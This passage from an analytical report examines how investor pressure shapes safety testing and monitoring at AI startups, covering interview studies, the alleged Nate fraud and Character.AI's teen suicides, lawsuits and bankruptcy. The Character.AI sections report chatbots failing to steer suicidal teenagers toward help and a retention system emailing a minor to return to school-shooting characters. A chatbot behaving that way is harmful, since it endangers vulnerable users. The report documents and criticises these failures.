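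The founders said most investors and clients could not judge an AI product, or did not care to. Thirteen of the 23 described "AI" as a label with no precise technical meaning, used to impress people who have money. One founder attributed investors' enthusiasm to fear, since a junior investor who passes on the next Lyft may have to explain that decision to the boss five years later. Founders complained about rivals who used the label without doing the work, and admitted using it the same way.

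They also adjusted their numbers. One founder said the accuracy figure had to be "90% or above" because people see a 9 and don't think about what it measures. If necessary, the founder said, the company would switch from "top 3" to "top 5" accuracy. Top-5 accuracy counts the model as right if the correct answer is among its five best guesses, so the switch raises the figure without changing the product.

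Another founder's experience is more worrying for testing. The founder's company had academic collaborators independently validate its models, and it deliberately used varied data so that the models would work outside the laboratory. Its results then looked worse than those of competitors who used more uniform data, which hurt its credibility. When the founder presented the science to investors, some dismissed it as a "science project". An investor who compares two accuracy figures without asking how each company got them in effect penalizes a company for testing honestly.

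Winecoff and Watkins conclude that founders responded to the pressure by adapting their external message but "did not necessarily alter their internal practices". Founders described selecting data carefully, checking validity, designing evaluations to suit the task, and having scientists on staff or as advisers. If their accounts are accurate, this counts against the simplest reading of Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory, in which companies put less effort into whatever investors do not reward.

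That claim is hard to check, and Winecoff and Watkins did not inspect anyone's code or test records. A founder talking to Princeton researchers has good reason to describe the company as rigorous. Rigour here also mostly meant that a model's predictions held up on new data, which a company can achieve without looking for rare, serious harms. Some of the interviews suggest that founders postponed other good intentions. Four founders hoped to build their ethical values into the product later and had made little tangible progress. Several knew that models can reproduce racial bias but thought race was irrelevant to theirs, or a priority only in fields such as healthcare and finance.

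Some founders dealt with the pressure by avoiding venture capital. Six were hesitant about it. One worry was that venture firms would judge an AI company by their experience of ordinary software and impose deadlines or targets that undermined sound methods. AI products also need expensive data labelling and continuous monitoring. A founder who had taken venture capital at an earlier startup said the investors wanted hype and press to raise the valuation in the next round and impress their own backers, when the business needed to grow slowly. Others wanted to keep control or protect employees' shares. Five used crowdfunding, which raises money from many small investors who get little say in running the company.

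Not every founder had this option. One called being able to decline money "a luxury", and Winecoff and Watkins note that Black, Latino and female founders raise less and so have fewer investors to choose from. The study is small and predates ChatGPT, and the researchers say it does not generalize to all AI founders. It is good evidence that founders felt pressure to look better than their data justified, but much weaker evidence that their testing held up despite that pressure.

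A consultant interviewed in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) made the harsher complaint that a company given $500 million to improve advertising will build something that promises better ads, "whether it does or not".

### "Just a prototype"

A demo can also become a product before anyone has decided that it is one. *This is Just a Prototype* (Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues, 2020) draws on interviews with eight people from three Finnish healthcare projects: a statistical tool to detect social marginalization, a speech-based tool to help with diagnosis, and an indoor navigation tool. The researchers chose healthcare because they expected people there to take more care over ethics than people in other fields.

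Several interviewees said they were only making a prototype, and one said that an experiment meant to show what was possible "doesn't really have any responsibility issues in it". But the teams were developing these prototypes with real customers and testing them in practice. None of the interviewees had plans for unexpected behaviour once the system was in use, and no project had actively considered misuse. Only the diagnostic team described any way of monitoring errors after release. A consultant on a data project thought the system "doesn't really make mistakes" because the algorithms did the calculations.

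The interviewees could name possible harms when asked, but had mostly not thought about them before. They had ordinary engineering habits that help with safety, including documentation, version control and error handling, so the paper's phrase "complete ignorance of ethical consideration" seems too strong. Five of the eight were junior staff. More importantly for funding, Vakkuri and colleagues called the projects "startup-like" because the projects were short of time and money, and did not study investors. The prototype excuse may be just as common in a university or a hospital.

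Both studies are dated in that the companies in them worked before startups could rent a strong general model. Researchers still cite the Finnish work, and *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of five years of studies, includes it. More recent studies have more evidence on how companies test and less on why.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams and a survey of people working on 86 agents that were in use or in pilots. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with expected answers. They relied on user feedback, monitoring, and A/B tests, which give two versions to different users and compare the results. These methods are good at finding common faults but poor at finding rare ones, and they find a fault only after users run into it. If one version harms one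 user in 10,000 and the other harms two, a test with 10,000 users per version would on average produce one case against two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Some teams lacked test sets for reasons other than carelessness. Teams in regulated fields had no public data to use, and two spent months collecting and labelling their own. Many teams also made up for weak testing by limiting what the agent could do. Among surveyed systems, 68% ran at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 47% ran fewer than five. If each step succeeds 95% of the time, a four-step run succeeds 81% of the time and a ten-step run 60%, so a person who catches errors early makes a big difference. Of the 31 respondents who described their evaluation methods, 74% used human checking.

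*AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products. About a quarter had no explicit criteria for evaluating them, 70% had developers test as a side task, and 63% had little confidence that a model update improved the product. Such a company could show investors an excellent demo without knowing whether the previous version was safer. However, Pan and colleagues' sample ranges from startups to global enterprises, and weak testing at large companies would suggest that fundraising is at most part of the explanation.

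### The Nate case

Nate was a shopping app that promised to complete a purchase on any retailer's website with one tap. Its founder, Albert Saniger, told investors that AI completed the purchases. US prosecutors charged him with securities fraud and wire fraud in April 2025. He has pleaded not guilty, and the details below are the authorities' allegations.

According to the complaint the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2025) filed alongside the criminal case, Nate raised $8 million from two venture funds in its seed round in early 2020 and about $34 million in its Series A in June 2021. Before one of the funds invested, an employee there successfully bought something through the app, then asked how often a human had to get involved. Saniger answered that automation succeeded 93% to 97% of the time, and over 99% for the company's target customers. In fact, contract workers, mostly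 in the Philippines, were completing virtually every order by hand. In June 2021, the month the Series A closed, an employee told Saniger that the automation rate was "essentially zero".

The SEC says that Saniger kept engineers on standby during demos to make sure that test purchases went through. He also gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses so that workers could promptly complete any orders those investors placed later. Trying the product at home was therefore not a reliable way to check a demo. An investor might have learned more by ordering from an email address the company didn't know and timing the order, since Saniger had told one fund that an average order took ten seconds, and human workers needed much longer.

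Nate measured its failures with a dashboard that showed the automation rate, but Saniger restricted access to it, told employees to keep the rate secret and called it a "trade secret", according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, in *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*. The SEC adds that he told the automation engineers not to report on the AI's progress to other staff. The main victims were investors, but this part of the case bears most directly on safety, because a company that hides its failure rate from its own employees will struggle to act on failures of any kind.

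In June 2022, *The Information*, a technology news site, questioned Nate's use of AI. The company could not complete its next funding round and closed in January 2023, leaving investors with losses of tens of millions of dollars. Saniger had sold $3 million of his own shares during the Series A.

The case has moved slowly. Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test*, a law-firm memo from mid-2026, reports that he was free on a $250,000 bond, that pretrial motions were due in September, and that the court had set a status conference for November 5, 2026. The SEC's civil suit was further behind because the agency had to serve him in Spain. The memo describes the case as the first about false AI claims to head for trial rather than settlement, so courts have not yet decided how far liability extends.

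### Where selective display becomes fraud

Most demos are nothing like Nate's. If Tansy's founders show the best of five takes and make no claim about how often the feature works, they are doing what nearly everyone does, and an experienced investor will assume they picked the best take. But if an investor asks how often it works and they answer "almost always" when their own records show 60%, they have made a false statement about something the investor plainly cares about. The SEC's claims against Saniger also cover leaving out facts that investors need to avoid being misled. So having a clinician secretly type the chatbot's answers would probably be a problem even if nobody said anything false, because the demo presents the answers as the software's.

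Older cases followed the same pattern. The SEC said the truck maker Nikola published a video of a prototype that seemed to be driving along a road but was rolling down a slope. Nikola paid $125 million without admitting or denying the findings. The former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, was accused of making up results for software that supposedly used AI to detect fraud, pleaded guilty, and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison.

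There is a grey area between these cases and the best of five takes. The founder who switched to top-5 accuracy would be reporting a true number, but it could mislead investors, depending on how it was labelled and what they understood the label to mean. Saniger's figure of 93% to 97% also had conditions, such as excluding credit card failures and out-of-stock items. The SEC's position is that no such condition could justify the figure, because people were doing the work.

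Fraud law covers reckless claims as well as deliberate lies, so it gives founders a reason to be accurate about what they claim. It gives them much less reason to measure how often their product fails. A founder who never measures the failure rate and never quotes a figure has probably not defrauded anyone. This can be worse for users than a founder who knows the rate and understates it to investors, because the second founder at least knows what needs fixing.

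### The case for demos

Requiring a full test set before every demo would still be a mistake. Most early ideas are bad, usually because nobody wants them. The first version of Tansy's safety tests would take an engineer two months and cost about $46,000, including a clinician's help. If the founders tested ten ideas that thoroughly, they would spend $460,000, or 15% of their seed round, and use up 20 of their 54 engineer-months. If they showed ten rough demos, dropped nine ideas and tested only the one they kept, they would spend a tenth as much on testing, and that product's users would be just as safe.

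Demos can use hidden human labour for good reasons. Designers sometimes have a person stand in for the software to learn whether people want a service before anyone builds it. Nate's use of workers to make purchases could have been a sensible experiment of this kind if Saniger had told investors about it. In a health product, a hidden clinician might also be safer than the chatbot that eventually replaces them.

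This defence seems right as long as the demo is used only as a demonstration. An investor who watches a made-up patient ask about a made-up rash is in no danger. The defence fails once real patients rely on answers that no one checks, and the projects Vakkuri and colleagues studied suggest that teams can reach that point while still calling their product a prototype. Teams interviewed by Pan and colleagues took a sensible intermediate step by releasing an agent to their own employees first, so that mistakes mattered less and someone was there to notice them.

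Raising money on the demo makes that point harder to notice. Investors have funded the product shown in the recorded demo, and the founders have perhaps 18 months to show that people use it. The quickest way is to open the demo to the public. Some early choices, such as not storing conversations, are also hard to reverse.

A founder can reduce the problem with very little effort by keeping the recordings of failed takes. On average, two of the five attempts at Tansy's booking feature will fail. Those two recordings are the first entries in a test set, and three successes in five is a rough first estimate of how often the feature works.

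## What do growth targets do to monitoring and incident handling? The case of Character.AI

Once founders release a product, they have to show investors that people use it. A consumer app with little revenue usually does this with sign-ups, time spent and retention (the share of users who return after, say, a month). All three tend to fall when the company ends harmful conversations, checks ages or blocks content. The best-documented case is Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters. It raised $150 million in 2023, faced lawsuits over the deaths of teenagers, and filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

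### How safeguards lower the figures

Suppose a companion app has 1,000 daily users. If 900 chat for ten minutes a day and the other 100 chat for four hours, the average is 33 minutes. Ending every session after an hour would cut the average to 15 minutes, even though the limit wouldn't affect 90% of users. If the heaviest users are also the most vulnerable, which is plausible for a companion app but not certain, the safeguard that helps them most also lowers the average the most.

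Age checks reduce sign-ups. If 10% of newcomers are minors whom the company turns away, and 15% of the adults give up when asked for proof of age, sign-ups fall by 23.5%. A company whose sign-ups had been growing by 14% a month would have to report a 13% drop for the month it introduced the check, so its founders would not want to introduce it in the month before a funding round.

Monitoring can also lower engagement because of false alarms. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves a real crisis, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In 100,000 conversations, it would interrupt 90 people in crisis and 999 people who were fine. The engagement figures would include up to 1,089 shortened sessions but would not measure any harm the company prevented. False alarms also annoy people, so a founder may have a decent reason to make the detector less sensitive.

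Growth targets can also affect what a company monitors. On a dashboard that tracks time spent, a teenager who confides in a chatbot for five hours a night looks like a highly engaged user. Someone would have to read the conversations to learn that the teenager is lonely and might need help.

This conflict is worse than the competition for effort that Holmstrom and Milgrom described because the safety work also lowers the metric, so even a company with unlimited money and engineers would face it.

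The strength of this pressure depends on what investors ask for. A business with monthly subscriptions earns the same from someone who chats for ten minutes a day as from someone who chats for four hours, and it spends less on computing for the first. Safeguards may also bring in users in the long run, if parents trust the app or advertisers are willing to appear on it. But a founder who needs to raise money in six months may not be able to wait for that.

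### From Google to a billion-dollar valuation

Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas built a chatbot at Google, which declined to release it. Google cited safety concerns, according to Wall Street Journal reporting described by Harrison Dupré in *OpenAI Just Hired a Guy Accused of Terrible Things*. In an interview with the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, Shazeer said large companies saw "too much brand risk" in launching anything fun, so he and De Freitas decided to do a startup and "maximally accelerate". His reason for founding a startup was close to the idea behind the judgment-proof problem, that a startup has less to lose.

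Character.AI's founders started the company in November 2021 and opened its website to the public in September 2022. The fullest account of what followed is the Kentucky Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which accuses the company and its founders of deceiving consumers and endangering children. It presents one side's case, and the public version redacts much of the company's internal data. Kentucky alleges that the founders endorsed minimum safety objectives in a February 2022 paper on LaMDA, a Google chatbot, then launched their own product without finishing the work needed to meet those objectives.

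Kentucky's complaint gives an account of the founders' departure from Google that does not fit its own dates. It says they left after a public controversy in June 2022, when an engineer claimed that LaMDA was sentient, but Character.AI had already existed for about seven months by then. The founders may well have known of Google's earlier concerns, but this controversy came too late to be one of them.

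In March 2023 a16z led Character.AI's $150 million Series A, which valued the company at $1 billion. The company had no revenue. The round was more than ten times the size of the median software Series A in Walker's 2026 figures.

Character.AI had no revenue, so its investor had to point to usage as evidence of growth. Wang (2023) announced the round for a16z in *Investing in Character.AI* and praised the "whopping two hours per day" that users spent on the platform on average. She wrote that the product's conversational empathy "captures and holds the consumer's attention". She also described a loop in which the company fed users' conversations back into its model, so that more use would improve the product and attract still more use.

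Wang joined the board. Her announcement does not mention safety, moderation or children. It is promotional, so a16z may have asked about all three in private, but any founder who read it would have learned which number had impressed a leading investor.

### "Not in 5 years when we solve all the problems"

Shazeer made his best-known remark in the 2023 a16z interview with Wang, after she asked him to confirm that users were still spending two hours a day on the platform. He replied that entertainment amounts to "imaginary friends that don't know you exist", that billions of people are lonely, and that AI friends were a good first use of the technology. He said a chatbot doctor would take much longer to launch because its makers would have to be very careful about false information, while a friend could launch quickly because making things up is acceptable in entertainment. He wanted to move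 fast because the technology was ready now, "not in 5 years when we solve all the problems".

In context, Shazeer seems to have been talking mainly about factual errors, though the quote alone can sound as if he knew the product was dangerous to children and did not care. Wang agreed and contrasted AI friends with self-driving cars, which have to meet a different standard. He then asked what standard people hold a comic book to.

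This argument has some merit. If a chatbot playing Napoleon gets the date of a battle wrong, nobody is hurt, and years of work on accuracy would have delayed a product that many people enjoyed. But users do not keep friendship and medicine separate. Wang's announcement had listed mental health among the possible uses and said that users were getting emotional support from characters when they felt down. According to Kentucky's complaint, Shazeer said in January 2023 that the product would be very helpful to people "who are lonely or depressed", and some of the product's characters had titles such as "therapist" and "doctor". A product that attracts depressed people will sometimes have to respond to suicidal ones.

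Shazeer also mentioned a technical limit that made monitoring more important. The model could take in only a few thousand tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, so even a "lifelong friend" character could draw on only about the last half hour of conversation. If a user mentioned suicide at the start of a two-hour session, the model would probably have lost that message long before the end. Only a separate system that kept a record could have connected it with what the user wrote later.

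### Two deaths

Juliana Peralta was 13 when she died by suicide in November 2023. According to her parents' lawsuit, which Kentucky's complaint summarizes, she had told a chatbot in October that she was planning to write a suicide letter. The complaint also cites a *60 Minutes* report that she mentioned her intention 55 times and that the app never alerted her parents or sought other help.

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide on February 28, 2024, according to the lawsuit filed by his mother, Megan Garcia. ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* also places his death in February. Harrison Dupré gives April 2024 in two articles, including *We Investigated Character.AI and Found a Horror Show. Now It's Bankrupt* (2026), but the family's court filing is the better source.

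Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts to a chatbot that acted as his romantic partner. Garcia (2025), in *Testimony of Megan Garcia*, told a Senate subcommittee that the chatbot never advised him to talk to a human, and that the platform had no way to notify an adult. She also said that the company had refused to let her see his final messages, claiming they were trade secrets. If her account is right, it was still withholding them a year and a half after he died.

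In August 2024, two months before Garcia sued, the founders returned to Google, along with other staff, in a deal that brought Character.AI $2.7 billion, 18 times what it had raised in its Series A. Shazeer then helped lead Google's Gemini project and moved to OpenAI in 2026. As with the founders in Dyck and colleagues' fraud study, the lawsuits do not seem to have hurt his career, although nobody accused him of defrauding investors.

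### Safeguards and lawsuits

Garcia sued Character.AI, both founders and Google on October 22, 2024. Kentucky's complaint lists the main safeguards the company announced from that day on, and the right-hand column below adds the lawsuits filed shortly before them.

| Announced | Safeguard | Recent lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| October 22, 2024 | Pop-up with a suicide helpline, changes to the model for minors, notice after an hour's use | Garcia's, the same day |
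| December 12, 2024 | Minors limited to characters that staff had reviewed, clearer warnings that characters are not people | Two Texas families', three days earlier |
| March 25, 2025 | Reports to parents on time spent and favourite characters | None in the previous three months |
| October 29, 2025 | No open-ended chat for under-18s from late November | Three more families', six weeks earlier |

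This pattern suggests that the company acted under legal pressure, but the lawsuits cannot explain everything. Changing a model for minors and testing it takes more than a day, so the work announced in October 2024 must have begun before Garcia filed. Perhaps the company had heard that a lawsuit was coming, or had planned the changes anyway. The delay in adding the helpline pop-up is harder to defend, because an engineer might need only a few days to build a first version that responds to certain phrases, and the company announced it 25 months after launch.

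Some of the safeguards were also weak. According to Kentucky, the app relied until late 2025 on whatever birth date a user typed in. Teenagers could avoid the reports to parents by changing the email address on their account. After the company announced its limits for under-18s, *60 Minutes* investigated, and researchers could still log in with a false age and click past the suicide-help message.

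Harrison Dupré and colleagues at the news site Futurism tested Character.AI in late 2024 and found popular chatbots devoted to suicide, eating disorders and school shootings. After they reported on the school-shooting chatbots, the company's system sent emails to an account registered to a minor, encouraging the user to return to them. A retention tool was still promoting content that a safety team should have removed. This could happen without anybody deciding to put growth first, if the reminder software recorded which characters a user had opened but not which ones were harmful.

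The company says it took safety seriously throughout. In early 2024 its website promised that the product "should never produce responses that are likely to harm users or others". In December 2024 its head of trust and safety advertised for contract moderators and invited applicants to "help build a function". Harrison Dupré reports in *Embattled Character.AI Hiring Trust and Safety Staff* that a spokesperson denied that the lawsuits had prompted the hiring, and said the company already had a "robust Trust and Safety team" and was still investing in it. The company also said it was building a separate experience for teenagers, with a model less likely to produce sensitive or suggestive content. It did not say how many people had worked on safety before the deaths.

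Either Apple or Google could have put pressure on the company much earlier by threatening to remove its mobile app, which both began distributing in May 2023, two months after the funding round. Garcia says the company marketed the app as safe for children aged 12 and older. Kentucky's chronology of the safeguards includes no demand from either store, so there is no good evidence that the stores caused any of the changes.

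The October 2025 limit was a real sacrifice for Character.AI. Of the 21.6 million US accounts created by March 2025, more than 2.1 million, or about one in ten, had a declared age under 18. That count excludes children who had claimed to be adults. The company called the limit "extraordinary" and, in many respects, more conservative than its peers' measures (Giella, 2026, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). Matthew Bergman, a lawyer for the families, called it a step in the right direction (Bloomberg Government, *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues*). Kentucky objects that minors could still use a feature called Stories, which it says includes explicit and violent scenarios, and that the company could withdraw the limit at any time.

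In January 2026 Character.AI and the other defendants moved to settle the families' lawsuits, including Garcia's, so the cases ended without a trial on whether the chatbots had caused the deaths. Kentucky sued the company on January 8. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Hit With First State Kids' Chatbot Harm Suit* (2026) describes the suit as the first chatbot harm case by a state. Later that year the company announced further measures, including more oversight of conversations and better help for users who express suicidal thoughts.

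### Why the money ran out

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Its chief executive, Colin Adams, blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). In court, the company cited high costs and potential liabilities from litigation and its dealings with regulators.

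Costs seem to have mattered more. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that, by the company's own account, the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal problems. The figures below come from Adams's court declaration, as reported in Koebler's article and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The monthly averages for 2026 are eight-month totals divided by eight.

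| Item | Per month |
|---|---|
| Computing, 2024 | $13.8 million |
| Computing, 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing, January–August 2026 | $7.0 million |
| Salaries and benefits, January–August 2026 | $2.5 million |
| Highest revenue from subscriptions | $2.8 million |
| Highest revenue from all sources | $5.3 million |

Even if the company had matched its best month for revenue in every month of 2026, its computing and staff costs would have exceeded its revenue by about $4 million a month, before legal fees.

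The two hours a day that users spent on the app also brought in little revenue. At $9.99 a month, $2.8 million is the revenue from about 280,000 subscribers, or 1.4% of the 20 million monthly users that Kentucky cites. Each extra hour that non-paying users spent on the app added to the computing bill. Until the company introduced advertising in mid-2025, ending long sessions early would probably have saved it money, unless it drove away subscribers. The main financial reason to want long sessions was that they improved the company's prospects in the eyes of investors, who were funding it on that basis.

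Most of the $2.7 billion from Google presumably went to shareholders, since at the rates of spending in the table the company could not have spent close to that much in two years. That would have left much less for anyone the company had harmed. The families who settled had an advantage that victims of most startups lack, because Google was also a defendant.

### The states' demands and the auction

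Two days after the bankruptcy filing, the attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia told the court what they wanted from any buyer. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), their conditions included age checks that do not rely on self-declared birth dates, limits on minors' open-ended chats, crisis safeguards, and the removal of characters posing as therapists or doctors. They also wanted all users to be able to delete their data before a sale. The states said they had negotiated with the company over similar terms before the bankruptcy without reaching agreement.

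Character.AI's draft sale contract ran to 48 pages but contained none of the states' nine conditions on user data (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The first bidder for the app, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI selected it. Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret, but the judge insisted on disclosure, and the backer turned out to be the New York investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In late November, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the sale.

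*Character.AI Chat Sale* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) cites California's attorney general as saying that the data for sale included risk scores Character.AI had given to users it had flagged. So the company was doing some monitoring by then. When that monitoring began and how staff responded to high scores would be better evidence of its safety practice than any of its public promises.

Smirks and Pangs won the December 1 auction with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) reports that $24.7 million of this was cash. Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Together the bids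 come to about 5% of the 2023 valuation. The sales still need approval from the court, which has scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8.

Character.AI says that the buyer will keep the service running, maintain its safety standards and receive no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. It can keep the last promise only to the extent that it knows which users are under 18. The states argue that weak age checks from 2022 to 2025 probably led it to classify many minors as adults. If so, those children's conversations would go to the buyer along with everyone else's. The lack of reliable age checks in the company's first years would therefore still affect children at its sale, and nobody can fully repair the problem now.

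*Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026) calls for the court to pause the sale of the data and models until it is clear how the company built the models and whether it had the right to use the data. Jones concedes that the assets would lose value during a pause. A long delay could also be risky for users if it left monitoring to a company that was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

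### What explains the early choices?

Lawsuits and regulators explain the timing of Character.AI's safeguards better than a lack of money does. Two months of a safety engineer's time, at the $40,000 assumed for Tansy, would have cost the company less than 0.03% of its Series A. It adopted its strictest safeguard, the 2025 limit on under-18s, when its monthly computing bill alone was nearly twice its highest monthly revenue. If money were the main obstacle to safety work, the company should have been most careful in 2023 and least careful in 2025.

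The investment by a16z cannot have caused the decision to launch quickly, because the product had been public for six months when the round was announced. The founders may have expected investors to reward speed, or a16z may have chosen founders who already favored speed. After investing, a16z praised the time users spent on the product, which probably reinforced the founders' approach. Neither Garcia nor Kentucky sued a16z, so those two cases gave the firm little reason to regret that praise.

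The comparison with Google is more revealing, since the same engineers worked on similar technology in both places. Google held its chatbot back while the startup released one, which supports the idea that a company with less to lose takes more risks. But Google's caution did not last, and by March 2023, when Wang announced the investment, LaMDA was already the basis of Google's public chatbot, Bard. Competition may have made large companies and startups alike less cautious. OpenAI, which is far richer than Character.AI ever was, now faces more than a dozen lawsuits over safety and deaths.

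Kentucky alleges that Character.AI's founders put growth ahead of safety, and the founders' public statements show that they valued speed. The evidence that they knowingly traded a particular safeguard for engagement is much weaker. The public version of Kentucky's factual allegations contains no direct proof that growth targets weakened the safeguards, such as a record of someone at the company rejecting a proposed safeguard because usage would fall. The redacted passages might contain such a record.

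Character.AI is also atypical of applied AI startups because it trained its own model, using about $2 million worth of computing by Shazeer's estimate. It began adapting open-weight models (ones anyone can download) only later, to save money. In its early years, it therefore had no supplier to do part of the safety work. A startup that rents its model has such a supplier, but if its investors reward the time users spend on its product, it has the same reason to avoid interrupting a long conversation.

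## What do small teams test, monitor and do when something goes wrong?

Lawsuits and the October 2026 bankruptcy filing made an unusual amount of Character.AI's history public. Most startups have no such public record, so the evidence on them comes mainly from researchers who asked people in the industry how they work. These studies probably make practice look somewhat better than it is, because people tend to describe their own testing favorably and founders who do none may not respond.

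### 161 studies, six of them on startups

In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues reviewed 161 studies of "responsible AI" work in companies, which covers fairness, transparency and privacy as well as safety. They started with 45 papers they already knew, searched databases in computer science and other fields, and followed citations until they found nothing new. They included only peer-reviewed work, published up to August 2025, that had questioned or observed people in industry. Interviews were the main method in 106 of the studies, with an average of 27 participants, and only two studies used controlled experiments.

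The review reports that before 2023, testing a model for bias was often a side project for one motivated employee, and that more companies have since introduced set procedures, documentation and specialist jobs. But more than 120 of the reviewed studies report that this work gets less priority than building and releasing products. Deng and colleagues add that startups have more trouble getting support for this work than large technology companies do, because startups are fighting to survive and have no dedicated team.

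The review cites only six of its 161 studies for that last finding, all published between 2020 and 2022. Two are the interview studies by Vakkuri and colleagues and by Winecoff and Watkins. The others are a study of German AI startups, a survey by Bessen, Impink and Seamans, and the two studies described below. All six were carried out before or around the time of ChatGPT's release. Most of the improvements the review describes came later, so these studies can't show whether small companies shared in them or fell further behind.

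The comparison with large companies is also indirect, because Vakkuri and colleagues had none to compare their three projects with, and Winecoff and Watkins interviewed only people at startups. The finding is plausible, since a company of five cannot have a dedicated safety team, but it is stronger evidence about staffing than about how often products hurt people. Deng and colleagues say that generative AI remains under-studied and that nobody yet knows what lasting accountability would look like at a startup.

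### Testing before ChatGPT

Startups often skipped testing long before they sold AI products. *Analysis of Software Engineering Practices in General Software and Machine Learning Startups* (2023) summarizes earlier research on ordinary software startups, which found that most had little or no quality assurance. Some teams did not test the first version of their product, and some startups considered standard engineering practices a waste of time.

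*Machine Learning Practices Outside Big Tech* (Hopkins and Booth, 2021) draws on interviews with 17 people, 12 of whom worked at startups. The rest included a venture investor, an analyst in a city government and people at two listed companies. No two companies evaluated their models in the same way, but all used several methods, the most important of which was checking hand-picked examples. One interviewee called this "weak but useful". Several companies then gave a trial version to real users, which was cheaper than testing in-house and showed which errors people cared about, but every mistake reduced trust in the company. Nearly all the organisations worried about releasing a biased model, but none had an effective way to measure fairness.

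Some problems came directly from a lack of money. One pet-care startup retrained its model whenever it had collected more videos of dogs, and each time performance could drop unpredictably. A richer company would have trained several versions and released the best one, but this startup could not afford to. It put off adding new kinds of data until users needed them, which kept the product steady but could also have left its gaps unfixed for longer. It kept old versions of its model and data only because Google had given it free cloud storage. Another startup said it was "too early" to keep versions, so it may have had nothing to return to if an update went wrong.

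A shopping startup set its recommendation model to maximize clicks, and the model began recommending blurry pictures and "weird" content. Anyone who watched only the click rate would have seen a success. The team found the fault by looking at the recommendations and then introduced stricter checks.

Staff did not write down most of what they learned from such faults. Only the city analyst described a systematic effort to record it. If one person resigns from a company of five, the company can lose everything it knows about a fault it fixed last year.

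Several interviewees were relaxed about errors because a person would make the final decision. A startup that sold diagnostic software called its model's blind spots "low risk", since at worst a patient would have a $300 procedure instead of a $50 to $60 one. Hopkins and Booth reply that the patient might not agree. They also cite research in which people deferred to a model even when they would have done better alone.

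Investors come up only briefly in the interviews. Two interviewees, one of them the investor, said that teams use accuracy figures to appease investors. Hopkins and Booth suspect that this leads some teams to delay adding more varied data because it can lower those figures. This is consistent with the experience of the founder in Winecoff and Watkins's study, whose honest tests made the company look worse than its rivals.

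Plenty of free advice was already available by 2021. Crockett, Colyer and colleagues (2021), in *Building Trustworthy AI Solutions*, had experts rate 77 published toolkits, including checklists and guidelines, against 33 criteria. No toolkit met every need, few came with examples of their use, and small businesses had hardly adopted them. They also consulted small and medium-sized British businesses at events in 2020 and 2021, and attribute the low uptake mainly to a lack of knowledge, skills and resources. Their definition of such businesses covers any company with fewer than 250 employees, including many that will never seek venture capital.

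A founder could understandably decide not to read 77 toolkits, which would take a full working week at half an hour each. Reading them may also change little. *On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes an experiment on 63 students and 105 professional developers that found no evidence that a professional code of ethics affected their decisions.

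Some of this is now out of date. Tansy rents its model, so it does not have to collect thousands of videos or pay for training. But the pet-care startup's main problem still occurs in a different form. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed in 2025 found that a newer model from their supplier could break a working product, and at least one kept an old model running alongside the new one for this reason.

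### What teams measure now

Newer studies have better data on how teams evaluate products built on language models. But most of this data is about whether the product does its job, and a product can get better at its job while becoming more dangerous.

Suppose the first version of Tansy's chatbot makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers, one of them dangerous. The second version makes 20 mistakes, four of them dangerous. Accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, but the number of dangerous answers has quadrupled. A team that counts all mistakes equally would judge the second version better and release it.

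The survey by Pan and colleagues suggests that most teams think first about quality. Technical performance, which included reliability and the ability to handle more users, was the top priority in developing AI agents for 38% of respondents, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. In interviews, teams said they currently put correct output ahead of security. Many relied on restrictions, such as letting the agent read a company's systems but not change them. This precaution is sensible for the 52% of agents whose main users were the company's own employees. It helps less with a public chatbot, which can do harm through what it says. It also doesn't stop an agent from leaking what it reads, and 69% of the agents in the survey retrieved confidential data.

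For monitoring, about half of the respondents who described their evaluation methods used a second AI model to grade the first one's answers. Every interviewed team that did this also had people check the results. Two of these teams had an expert read the answers with uncertain grades and a random sample of the rest. The weekly reading proposed for Tansy is close to this routine, so it is realistic. Some faults take much longer to show up. A team with an insurance product learned of its errors only when someone lost money or a patient's approval came late.

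Companies publish even less safety work than they seem to do. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for public information about 30 leading agents. They found none for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%), compared with 17% of all entries. Only four agents had a published safety evaluation of the agent itself rather than the model inside it. Nearly all of the 30 ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, so many of their developers, like Tansy, can point to the supplier's tests but are responsible for their own additions. An empty entry may mean that a company tested without saying so. Every developer had four weeks to correct its entry, and only four sent substantive comments.

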